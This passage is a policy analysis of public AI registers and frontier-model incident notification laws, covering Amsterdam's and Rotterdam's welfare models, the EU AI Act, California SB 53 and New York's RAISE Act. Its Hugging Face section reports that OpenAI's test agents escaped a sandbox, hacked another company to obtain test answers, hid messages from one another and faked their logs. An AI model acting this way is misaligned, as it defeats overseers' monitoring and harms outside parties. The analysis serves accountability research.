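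The cases favour Cath and Jansen on what a reader can learn from a register. Readers could not have used Smart Check's entry to monitor how the system behaved. The entry still contains the city's favourable claims and omits the results that ended the project. Muis, Schäfer and Straatman, who had reviewed algorithms with Dutch public bodies, also wrote of the register's "flawed promise of transparency" in *Applied ethics for government algorithms & AI projects* (2024).

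The best defence of the registers is more modest than Floridi's. An interior ministry official told Digital Government that registration is "just the starting point" and gives regulators somewhere to begin. The Tilburg case partly supports this. The cases don't show whether cities should use such systems, although Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check after testing the model on real applications.

The table compares the Dutch and Canadian fields with the sources that answered each question about Smart Check.

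| Question | Dutch register | Canadian register | Smart Check: where the answer was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. System and responsibility | Name, organisation and contact details; supplier, if filled in | ID, name, department, developer and vendor | The entry |
| 2. Version | Months of first and last use, if filled in; no version | Status and date | The code, and results from before and after the correction, all from the city |
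| 3. Purpose and data | Purpose, data and technical design | Description, capabilities and data sources | The entry, in outline; the city's technical documents, in full |
| 4. Known risks and tests | Considerations, risk management and names of impact assessments; sometimes a link | Results, in the department's own words | The city's bias tests and the totals it calculated for the journalists |
| 5. Input and output in this case | Nothing | Nothing | Group totals only; the city could not release individual records |
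| 6. People and safeguards | The planned human checks | Primary users; little on how they exercise judgement | The entry, for the plan; the city's internal evaluation, for how caseworkers used the model's explanations |
| 7. Other uses | Other organisations' entries, through the supplier's name or matching text | Other entries with the same vendor | Not an issue, since the city developed the model for its own applications |

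## Reading frontier-model notifications

Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check covered a single model that the city had built for one purpose. A frontier model may be used in thousands of products that its developer has never seen. The developer's documents, some public and some available only to an authority, describe the model but not those products.

### The EU's two-week notice

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once a provider has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model. Under the relevant articles, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman in *CHAPTER V*, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it. Developers usually plan their computing budget before training starts, so a notice may arrive before anyone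 knows how the model behaves.

The notice must include the information showing that the model meets the condition, which could be little more than a figure for computing power. Providers email it to the Commission's AI Office, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a summary by the Sorbonne's AI centre. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the rules, so gaps in an older model's paperwork may not yet be a breach.

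The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the Commission's duty to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Act sets no date for the first version, and it is not clear whether the Commission has published the list yet. The list would help an investigator mainly by confirming that a provider owes the AI Office further documents.

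Those documents could be much more useful. Article 55 requires providers to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets more detailed requirements. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market. After a serious incident, a first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories must also report the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed.

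Unlike the registries in the earlier sections, the Code formally covers the fifth and sixth questions. But the reports go to the authorities, and signatories publish summaries of their model reports only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, and any inquiry it has opened since may well be confidential too.

### California's four records

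California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and that total includes any later fine-tuning. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out four kinds of record:

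| Record | Main contents | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | How the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models and responds to incidents | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons | The public |
| Transparency report | Release date, intended uses and restrictions; from large developers, also summaries of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
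| Internal-use summary (large developers) | Catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incident report | Date, reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether it involved internal use | Within 15 days of discovery | The same office |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the emergency office, which must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

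"Catastrophic" here covers only risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by evading control. The definition excludes, for example, a chatbot whose bad advice kills one patient.

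Two of the law's less prominent provisions could help an investigator. The first requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An outdated claim like the one in Smart Check's entry could therefore have legal consequences for a frontier developer. The second requires a developer that redacts a published document, for example to protect a trade secret, to keep the unredacted information for five years, which is far longer than most logs are kept.

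Version tracking is also a weak point here, because an updated model needs a new transparency report only if it is "substantially modified." Large developers set out in their own frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users might not qualify.

The public cannot obtain incident reports under California's public records law. But state officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). From 2027, the emergency office must also produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed.

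### New York starts in January

New York's RAISE Act imposes a duty that looks more like registration. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists its contents as the company's identity and contact details, plus its owners if it is privately or closely held. An investigator could use these details to work out where to send a subpoena, but they don't describe the model.

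New York's deadline for incident reports is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. The difference could matter a good deal when a developer deletes inputs and outputs after 30 days, as Anthropic did by default in 2025, because a report that arrives on the fifteenth day leaves little time to demand the logs. The reports must cover the same four items as in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The department could perhaps ask for more later, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes its rulemaking powers as broad.

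Illinois has passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three states together for their laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The federal gap

The federal government briefly had a notification scheme of its own. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the Commerce Department any training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the resulting models, and how the models performed in safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

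Three proposals from late 2026 would put a new regulator in the same department. The publication Transformer reported in December that all three provide for evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator would presumably have an application and a decision on file for each one. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could keep their own records. Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards, so its evaluations would have no fixed federal benchmark. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 as a commitment to more internal oversight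 and independent audits. The auditors' reports could be valuable evidence if investigators can get them.

### The model and the product built on it

People rarely use a frontier model by itself. A software company adds its own instructions, connects the model to tools such as a payment account, and sells the result to customers, who may use it in ways the company did not expect. A failure can come from the model, the company's additions, or the customer's use, but a model notification covers only the model.

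In a hypothetical case, a chain of veterinary clinics in California uses an agent to reorder medicines. A small software company built the agent on a frontier model. The company told the agent never to let stock run out and gave it access to a wholesaler's website and the clinics' credit line. A staff member must approve any order above 100 items.

On 9 February 2027 the wholesaler changes its catalogue, so that a product number that used to mean one vial of anaesthetic now means a case of 50. The agent orders 60, as it does every month. It receives 3,000 vials and a bill for $60,000 instead of $1,200. The safeguard counts items, not dollars, so nobody has to approve the order. The clinics reach their credit limit, cannot buy other medicines and cancel two days of operations.

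The model's developer had published a transparency report in October. It names the model, lists "agentic tasks" among the intended uses and summarises tests of whether the model helps with weapons and cyberattacks. Even if the report is accurate and complete, it doesn't help explain the order. An investigator needs the software company's instructions, the approval rule, the catalogue page as the agent saw it and the log of what the agent did next.

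The model may still have contributed to the incident. Suppose the developer had released a small update a week earlier, and the older version would have paused for confirmation because the total was unusual. The investigator could test this by giving both versions the same instructions and catalogue page, if the developer still had the older version. But the developer might have thought the update too small to require a new report, and the software company might have set its product to use the newest version automatically, without recording which version it used.

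SB 53 does not require anyone to report the failure. The software company did not train the model, so it is not a frontier developer, and the loss is far too small to count as a catastrophe. The EU's database of high-risk systems would not have covered the agent, since ordering stock is not one of the listed uses. China's registration procedure for applications probably connects a product to its model, but the Western notification schemes have no equivalent, so even an official with access to every confidential file could not look up which other clinics were using the same agent.

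### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident at a frontier developer happened before any product was involved. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had carried out the attack.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes what was known that month. OpenAI had been testing how well agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. Researchers had switched off the filters that block such activity in public products and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the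 test.

Hugging Face could not have traced the intrusion to OpenAI through any published record, because it had only the traces of the intrusion and no name to look up. The unreleased model also had no transparency report, because SB 53 requires one only when a developer makes a model available for others to use.

The state also considered the incident outside the reporting duty. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, in four ways. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might meet parts of the fourth definition but doubted that it met all of them, particularly the risk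 requirement. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the emergency office said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Evidence published later that month weakens this conclusion. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated with OpenAI's permission and found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking a log closely resembles deceiving the developer's monitoring, so that part of the definition now seems easier to satisfy than it did in July. The part about catastrophic risk is still debatable. The emergency office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

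A compulsory report would have added little anyway. OpenAI's public statement already covered most of what the four fields ask for. Arnold and Llerena list what was still missing:

- how secure the sandbox was;
- what instructions and incentives the agents had;
- how their safeguards differed from those of public models;
- how OpenAI detected the breach, and how long that took;
- whether there had been similar incidents before.

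METR and Redwood got further, but within limits that OpenAI set. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. They could therefore answer much of the fifth question, about what the system did, but could not investigate much of the sixth. The faked logs show why investigators should be wary of relying on records that an agent can edit.

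State officials had to ask OpenAI for the rest of the information. On 3 August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company, as the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI three weeks later, and California did the same at the end of September.

In November California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all these incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Radar Digital's *California sues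 OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports the attorney general's claim that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents.

These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI had already disclosed some things voluntarily. Duball reports that on 30 September OpenAI announced it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models. In August it had also asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

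The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, although an unfair-competition claim can rest on breaches of other laws. The attorney general had subpoenaed the company, which would have been possible without any notification scheme. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. That is a problem for any scheme whose deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, because a developer with poor monitoring gets more time.

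### The missing risk tiers

Outsiders have made better use of the published documents. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, first accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February 2026, over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law.

The second accusation, in September, is easier to check. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explain it step by step. In May OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. In it, the company undertook to assess each new model for four risks and assign it a tier from one to three for each:

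- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards, in which OpenAI describes each new model and its tests, contained any of these tiers.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer framework explains how its practices match particular legal requirements. Under the older framework, it had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest rating. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

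The reply does not explain why the tiers are missing. OpenAI may have assigned them internally and failed only to publish them, which would be less serious. The public documents don't show whether it did, but the attorney general could find out by asking for the assessments and their dates. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, which is small for a company of this size, but a finding that OpenAI had broken its own framework might influence other lawsuits.

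The Midas Project compared OpenAI's published promise with a set of its system cards, without needing access to the company. It could do this because the framework was specific. If OpenAI had promised only to "consider" loss of control, nobody outside the company could have shown that anything was missing.

The tiers matter to the Hugging Face case because GPT-5.6 Sol, judging by its name, belongs to the family that should have had a loss-of-control tier. But a published tier would have been a general judgement about the model and would not have revealed the flaw in the sandbox or the agents' message board.

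### Who should be able to read the reports

Confidentiality has a practical justification. A company that expects its report to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit will let its lawyers write it, and will probably report as little as the law allows. An early report may also describe a security flaw that other companies have not yet fixed. Arnold and Llerena want much fuller reports, but they accept that companies need assurances about their confidential information. They suggest that the law could let companies combine and anonymise some reports.

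Outsiders cannot tell whether the system is working. The public cannot read any critical safety incident reports that developers may have filed in California, and so cannot judge whether they have helped an investigation. An absence of reports would be just as hard to interpret. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that none of the companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed. She added that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying" with it.

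Voluntary openness is not a dependable substitute. Arnold and Llerena note that the companies that disclose the most attract the most scrutiny, which gives others a reason to disclose less. Outside investigators also depend on the company's goodwill. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the employees reported having been the contact for METR and Redwood. The company said the three had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies.

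One compromise is for the government to check the companies' claims on the public's behalf. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, argues for this approach under SB 53, with developers designing their own safety practices and disclosing the evidence behind them, and public bodies verifying that evidence. The report concludes that California still needs stronger evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. Some of its contributors now work for the emergency office, Anthropic or OpenAI.

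The Hugging Face case supports that conclusion but also suggests that checking by officials alone would not be enough. Arnold and Llerena observe that academics, policy specialists and employees of rival companies asked many of the most useful questions about the breach, and could do so only because the basic facts were public. A sensible rule might keep a report confidential until the flaw is fixed and then require its publication, with redactions like those SB 53 already allows in frameworks and transparency reports. The developer would have to keep the full text for the attorney general or a court.

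The table sets the notifications against the seven questions and adds where an investigator of the veterinary clinics' order would have to look.

| Question | Public part | Sent to an authority | The clinics' order: where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. System and responsibility | Developer, model and contact details | Ownership, in New York's disclosure statement | The clinics' contract with the software company |
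| 2. Version | Release date; a new report only after a substantial modification | In the EU, the model involved in a serious incident | The software company's settings and the developer's record of updates |
| 3. Purpose and data | Intended uses and restrictions; training data, under separate laws | Possibly more detail, in EU model reports | The agent's instructions and the wholesaler's catalogue |
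| 4. Known risks and tests | Safety framework; summaries of tests for catastrophic risks | Summaries of risks from internal use; EU model reports | The software company's own tests, if it made any |
| 5. Input and output in this case | Nothing | A short statement in California and New York; inputs and outputs under the EU Code; serious incidents only | The agent's log |
| 6. People and safeguards | Planned safeguards for the model | Failed safeguards, under the EU Code | The approval rule, and interviews with clinic staff |
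| 7. Other uses | Nothing about products built on the model | Nothing about products built on the model | The software company's customer list |

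## Checking an entry against the system: Rotterdam's welfare model

Few readers of a registry entry can inspect the system it describes. Rotterdam's model for selecting welfare recipients is an exception, because the city gave journalists the code, the working model and, by accident, the training data. The entry is still in the Dutch national register, so it can be compared with the model.

### The entry

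The Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients* describes a model that Rotterdam used from January 2017 to February 2022 to help decide which benefit recipients to call in for an interview. The model scored each recipient from 0, a high chance that the benefit was lawful, to 1, a high chance that it was not. The city invited the people with the highest scores, unless it had investigated them recently. It built a new model every year from the latest results. An income consultant investigated each case and decided whether the person was entitled to the benefit.

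The city labels the model a high-risk AI system but leaves the impact assessment field empty. Under "considerations", it states that the algorithm "does not process information that can directly lead to discrimination", and gives nationality, age and health status as examples. It adds that it could not rule out a link between some inputs, such as language skills, and nationality or origin. It also says that it has stopped developing an improved model.

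### How the model produced a score

Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* explains that the city built the model from data on roughly 12,700 people it had already investigated and labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The "fraud" label also covered unintentional breaches, such as honest mistakes on a form.

Software then built 500 small decision trees from 315 pieces of information about each person. Each tree is a series of at most nine questions, such as whether the recipient is a woman, and the answers lead to a number. The software built the trees one after another, each to correct the errors of the trees before it. To score a recipient, it added up the 500 numbers and scaled the total to between 0 and 1. In an invented example with only three trees, the numbers +0.4, −0.1 and +0.2 would total 0.5 before scaling.

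The effect of one answer depends on the others, so having a child might raise one person's score a lot and another's hardly at all. An investigator has to run the model to work out how it scores parents, because a list of its inputs doesn't show how they combine.

The city ranked about 30,000 recipients and investigated about 1,000 of them a year. Both the city and the journalists counted the top tenth of scores as high risk. That would be about 3,000 people, but the city did not usually investigate the same person two years in a row.

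### Nearly two years of requests

Lighthouse Reports worked on the investigation with the magazine WIRED and several Dutch partners. The team sent more than a hundred records requests in eight European countries, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023). It usually began by asking an agency's press office whether the agency used machine learning to predict fraud, what the system was called and what kinds of data it used, all of which a good register would have listed.

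Rotterdam was the most open of the agencies. In response to the first request, it released the source code, the list of inputs, evaluations of the model and a handbook for its data scientists. Lighthouse Reports and the broadcaster VPRO used this material for a partial audit, *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, in December 2021. But the city withheld the file that calculates the scores, arguing that fraudsters could use it to avoid detection. The journalists replied that people can hardly change their age, which was the most influential input.

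The journalists and the city discussed several compromises, including tests on an isolated computer in the city's basement, but the city repeatedly backed out at the last moment. An independent committee heard the journalists' appeal in September 2022. Its chair, who was unfamiliar with such files, asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF. Days later, the city agreed to hand over the model. It took the journalists nearly two years to get all the material.

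The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each input instead. The web file with the charts turned out to include the underlying records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The journalists restricted access to the records and decided to delete them after publication.

The register almost certainly did not lead the journalists to the model. *Gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's own court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had described the algorithm publicly in April 2021 and criticised the city for having no complete register. In March 2022 the interior minister told parliament that Rotterdam had recently put a first version of its register online, with an entry on this algorithm (Leijten and Bruins Slot (2022), in *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken*). By then the journalists already had the code.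 The national register opened in December 2022, after they had also obtained the model file.

The minister presented the city's register as a response to the auditors' criticism, so an investigation of the model helped produce the entry. People the model selected in its first four years had no entry to look up at the time.

### Two tests of fairness

The journalists first tested **statistical parity**, which means that the model flags the same share of two groups as high risk:

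P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

Here d = 1 means the model flags a person, and G is the person's group, for example 1 for women and 0 for men. The left side is the probability that the model flags a woman, and the right side is the probability that it flags a man.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model flags 72 of 600 women (12%) and 28 of 400 men (7%), so it fails the test. But if the women are younger on average, age could explain some or all of the gap.

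**Controlled statistical parity** removes such differences. It requires equal shares among people whose other characteristics, C, are the same:

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

To test this, the journalists made two copies of the whole dataset, listed everyone as a woman in one and as a man in the other, and ran both through the model. Suppose it flags 105 of the 1,000 people when they are listed as women and 95 when the same people are listed as men. Being listed as a woman then makes a person about 1.1 times as likely to be flagged, compared with 1.7 times in the first test, so most of the original gap came from other characteristics that differ between women and men.

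Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in Rotterdam's high-risk group as in the data as a whole. But when the journalists changed only parenthood, parents with one child were over-represented by a factor of just 1.09. Other characteristics common among parents, such as a past relationship, had raised their scores.

Other characteristics had larger effects of their own:

- **Language.** The model flagged about 2.2 times as many people when the journalists gave everyone poor Dutch as when they gave everyone good Dutch.
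- **Gender.** Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged.
- **Age.** Changing only age could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher.
- **Combinations.** The model flagged a profile of a migrant mother more than five times as often as that of a single Dutch man.

### How far the results go

The tests show whom the model flagged but not which flags were wrong, because the journalists never received the "fraud" and "no fraud" labels. They therefore could not compare error rates, as Amsterdam later did for its own model. If young recipients broke the rules more often, an accurate model would also flag more of them. But the records could equally reflect where inspectors had looked. Some came from anonymous tips and from campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood.

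The training data gave good reason to distrust the high scores for young people. Only 52 people in it were under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with around 21% of a random sample of the city's recipients. The journalists repeated their tests on artificial data and mostly got similar results. One exception was the simple comparison by gender, in which the model flagged slightly more men.

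The model's accuracy was modest. In the city's 2017 pilot, about 40% of investigations of high-scoring people led the city to stop a benefit or reclaim money, compared with 30% in a control group, according to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018). In a later internal evaluation, the model performed 50% better than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh given the pilot results, but even in the pilot, about 60% of investigations of high-scoring people gave the city no reason to stop a benefit or reclaim money.

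Rotterdam accepted the overall findings of bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of inputs four times before it suspended the model in 2021. The code contained a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

### The entry beside the records

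The table compares the entry with the city's own documents and the journalists' findings.

| Field | In the entry | In other records |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January 2017 to February 2022 | The pilot began in January 2017; the city last used the model in 2021 |
| Purpose | Choosing people for an interview about whether their benefit is still correct | The project's internal name was "welfare fraud analytics" |
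| Impact assessment | Blank | The city made a privacy assessment for the pilot, dated 20 January 2017 |
| Sensitive information | No nationality, age or health status | Age was by far the most important input; several others concerned health |
| Data | Two city databases, with benefit amount and family situation as examples | 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance |
| Human intervention | A consultant investigates and decides | The city's later letter to the council agrees |
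| Oversight | An external committee, "expected" in early 2022 | The city had stopped using the model by then |
| Supplier | Not mentioned | Accenture, a consulting firm, helped build the model |

Some of these differences are matters of emphasis. In *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), Gemeente Rotterdam insisted that a re-examination was a periodic interview that mostly turned up mistakes, not a fraud investigation. Yet the city's 2018 project report listed a better chance of catching fraudsters among its aims. Lighthouse Reports also describes home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. The wording affects searches too. The entry's English text never uses the word "fraud", so a journalist who searched for that word or for "Accenture" could have missed it.

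The blank assessment field, by contrast, would have made the city look worse than it was. Rotterdam had made at least one privacy assessment, and the journalists obtained a copy, whereas DUO, the student-finance agency, had made none. It is less clear whether Rotterdam repeated the assessment for each yearly model. The blank was probably an oversight, because another of the city's entries in the Algorithm Register, *Rights of Rotterdam residents*, lists both a privacy and a human-rights assessment. The city last changed the two entries on the same day in July 2024.

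The statement about sensitive information is much more serious. Its claims about age and health are false for the model the journalists tested, though its claim about nationality may be true, since the closest proxy for ethnicity they found was language.

The city might even have been able to defend using age. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) reports that a committee convened by the foundation Algorithm Audit considered age an acceptable criterion for selecting people for these interviews, but rejected gender, low literacy and visits to a psychologist. But a reader of the entry could not have weighed the case for using age, because the city had written that the algorithm did not use it.

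### Could the statement be about another year's model?

Rotterdam rebuilt the model every year, and the journalists tested the one from 2020 and 2021. The statement might therefore describe a different version. A public letter of 25 August 2021 from Richard Moti, the alderman responsible for welfare at the time, is the best evidence on this point. It lists all 315 inputs with their relative importance and marks those that the city removed that year. These are some of the inputs that van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, reproduce from it:

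| Input | Importance (age = 100) | Removed in 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100.00 | No |
| Days since the city set a language requirement | 15.15 | Yes |
| Days exempt from job applications for medical reasons | 13.82 | Yes |
| Number of children | 10.85 | No |
| Being a woman | 9.90 | Yes |
| Unable to work because of psychological problems | 7.33 | Yes |
| Unable to work because of physical problems | 3.94 | Yes |

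The claim about health could be true of the revised list if the city also removed any other health inputs. The claim about age is false both before and after the revision. Only 70% of the inputs in the 2017–2018 list were still there in 2020–2021, so an early model could conceivably have left out age. Even then, the claim would be false because it covers the whole period.

The English entry is an automatic translation, which may have altered the meaning slightly but is unlikely to have added "age" to the list by mistake. The city may also have meant only that its use of age did not amount to discrimination, but the sentence would then be very badly worded, since it names age as something the algorithm does not process.

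The most likely explanation may be that someone wrote the text in 2021 with a planned replacement in mind. The city's governance plan of July 2021 already provided for a register and an advisory board, and the entry still describes the oversight committee as expected in early 2022. The city had put the old model on hold by mid-2021, so the revised version may never have selected anyone. If this is right, the entry gives the dates of the models the city had used but describes the safeguards planned for their replacement.

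Nobody corrected the statement later. The same field also records that the city had stopped developing the replacement, which the press reported in the summer of 2023. So someone seems to have edited the field after Lighthouse Reports published its findings that March and left the claim about age in place.

The entry also gives a single description for at least four yearly models, whose inputs changed several times. Better wording would not fix this, because a sentence about health could have been true of one year's model and false of the next. A short dated list of each model's inputs and test results would have solved most of the problem.

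### An interview in October 2019

In an invented case, Rotterdam invites a 29-year-old mother to an interview in October 2019 and then cuts her benefit. Years later, her lawyer finds the model's registry entry and wants to know why the city picked her.

The entry names the city and the department responsible, which answers most of the first question. But the city also chose people at random and through themed investigations, so the lawyer cannot tell from the entry whether the model picked her client. In 2021, Rotterdam's court of audit found that welfare recipients could not properly see the model's role in their invitations. The minister told parliament in 2022 that an agency must tell a person when an algorithm has led to an investigation, and explain how the algorithm works.

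On the second question, the lawyer learns only that the city built a new model each year. Lighthouse Reports' tests are a useful guide to the 2019 model, but she would need that year's file to know how it treated her client.

The entry gives some useful information about the model's purpose and data. It names the two databases, Socrates and RWM/Raak, which the lawyer could quote in a records request. But one of its examples of the data, the benefit amount, is doubtful, because van Schie and colleagues noticed that the list of inputs had nothing on the amounts people received. And if the lawyer believed the entry's statement about age, she would dismiss the best explanation for a 29-year-old's high score.

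She learns of one known risk, the possible link between language and origin. She finds no accuracy figures, no results for women or parents, and no sign of the privacy assessment.

The entry doesn't include the data the model received or the score it calculated in this case, but her client may be able to get them. At the journalists' suggestion, some recipients used European privacy law to request their risk scores and the information behind them, and the city provided both. A request made years later would succeed only if the city had kept the records.

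The entry's description of the human check is accurate but incomplete. A consultant made the final decision, but caseworkers' opinions of recipients also went into the score, so the consultant was examining a suspicion that came partly from colleagues in the same service. The lawyer would not learn this from the entry, nor whether any other city used a similar model.

The lawyer could have discovered the error about age without the yearlong fight for the model file. The alderman's letter lists age as the first of the model's 315 inputs, which is enough to show that the model used it. The journalists needed the file to measure how strongly each characteristic affected the scores.

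## Checking whether an entry has changed: the US Homeland Security inventory

US federal agencies publish a new inventory of their AI uses every year, whereas Rotterdam kept a single description for a model it rebuilt every year. Anyone who keeps the old inventories can see what has changed. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also revised its inventory in mid-2026, and some of the edits removed information an investigator would want.

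### What agencies have to publish

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the form. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to publish their 2025 inventories by 28 January 2026. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Each entry covers one use of AI, so a product used for two purposes should have two entries. Agencies can report 20 routine uses, such as transcribing meetings, collectively.

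The form has 23 general fields. They include the stage of the use (pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired), the problem the agency wants to solve, the system's outputs, its start date, the vendor and the training data. There is no field for the version, the logs or past incidents.

Agencies answer nine more questions about risks and safeguards, but only for uses that are both fully deployed and "high-impact". A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses, including many in law enforcement, are high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular one is not.

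DHS's January inventory listed 238 uses of AI. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, counted 55 as high-impact, 134 as not high-impact and 49 as "presumed high-impact but determined not". Hendrix also found that the risk management fields were more than 80% empty. The labels explain most of the empty fields, because DHS did not have to fill them in for the 183 uses (77%) in the last two categories.

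DHS often justifies the third label by arguing that the AI only supports a person's decision. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, objects that people cannot judge independently of an output they have already seen. One of her examples is a network of surveillance towers that alerts border agents when it detects a person. DHS considers the towers not high-impact because the AI "merely alerts" the agents. Froude replies that the agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. She is probably right about the towers, but her general argument would make almost any tool an officer consults high-impact.

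Each use also has an ID, and an agency must not reuse the ID of a retired use, so entries should be easy to follow from year to year. However, agencies may remove the ID column from the public copy, which may be why Das and colleagues had no lasting identifier.

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that immigration agents use to identify people they stop. An agent photographs a person's face, fingerprints or identity document, and the app sends the images to government matching systems. These return possible matches from existing records, with names and other personal details. 404 Media, a technology news site, revealed the app through leaked emails.

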